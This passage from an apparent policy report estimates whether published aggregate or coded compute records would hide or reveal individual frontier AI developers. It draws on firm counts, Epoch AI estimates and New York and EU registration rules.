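They expect more competition at the top and name xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. Of these, only xAI had kept up on the mid-2025 list. Mistral's larger model took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and each of Inflection's two took about 10^25, compared with 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3.

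Including more firms in a reported total hides each firm's compute a little better, but less than the number of firms would suggest. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of all training compute, so the many smaller ones could add only about a tenth to a total. In the invented five-firm example, the second-largest firm could estimate the largest firm's compute to within 9%. If small firms added a tenth to the total, that margin would widen to about 12%, assuming outsiders can estimate the small firms' compute as accurately as the others'.

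Large developers are harder to identify when they have rivals of similar size than when there are many small firms. If a coded record showed a total of 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, it could belong to Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta's lab under Epoch AI's intervals, which would only just exclude OpenAI. A record of 650,000 would fit SpaceXAI or, at the bottom of its interval, Meta. In either case, size alone wouldn't identify the developer, but one more field in the record probably would.

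### How large would be large enough?

The answer depends on how much detail the agency publishes. Suppose a record has five fields (provider, site, chip type, size band and quarter) and each rules out half of the remaining firms, so that together they cut the group by a factor of 32. Leaving eight possible firms, which still gives a reader a one-in-eight chance of guessing correctly, would take 256 similar firms. The 85 firms in the generous conversion for 2030 would leave fewer than three. If the agency published only the size band and quarter, 32 similar firms would be enough.

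The calculation depends on the firms being similar, so the number of firms, not models, whose compute in a given quarter is within a factor of two of the largest developer's is a better measure than a count of everyone above the threshold. By Epoch AI's median estimates, there were four such firms at the end of 2025, including OpenAI itself. A number near 32 looks possible by 2030 only in Epoch AI's aggressive scenario, which has 56 models near the largest run. That count includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest run, and nearly every model would have to come from a different firm.

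Official figures should soon replace some of the guesswork. New York uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California, and developers above them must register with the state by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Even if the state published only the number of registrations, that would provide a count of firms, which the forecasts lack. In the EU, providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's reaching the EU threshold, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk, subject to protection for confidential business information, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*. Anyone could sort such a list by provider to count the firms.

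Neither source would give the sizes of training runs, however, and whether the largest developers can hide depends on those sizes. For 32 runs to be as large as the biggest one, the biggest could use no more than about 3% of the year's training compute. The lowest share that Kumar and Manning included in their forecast was 5%.
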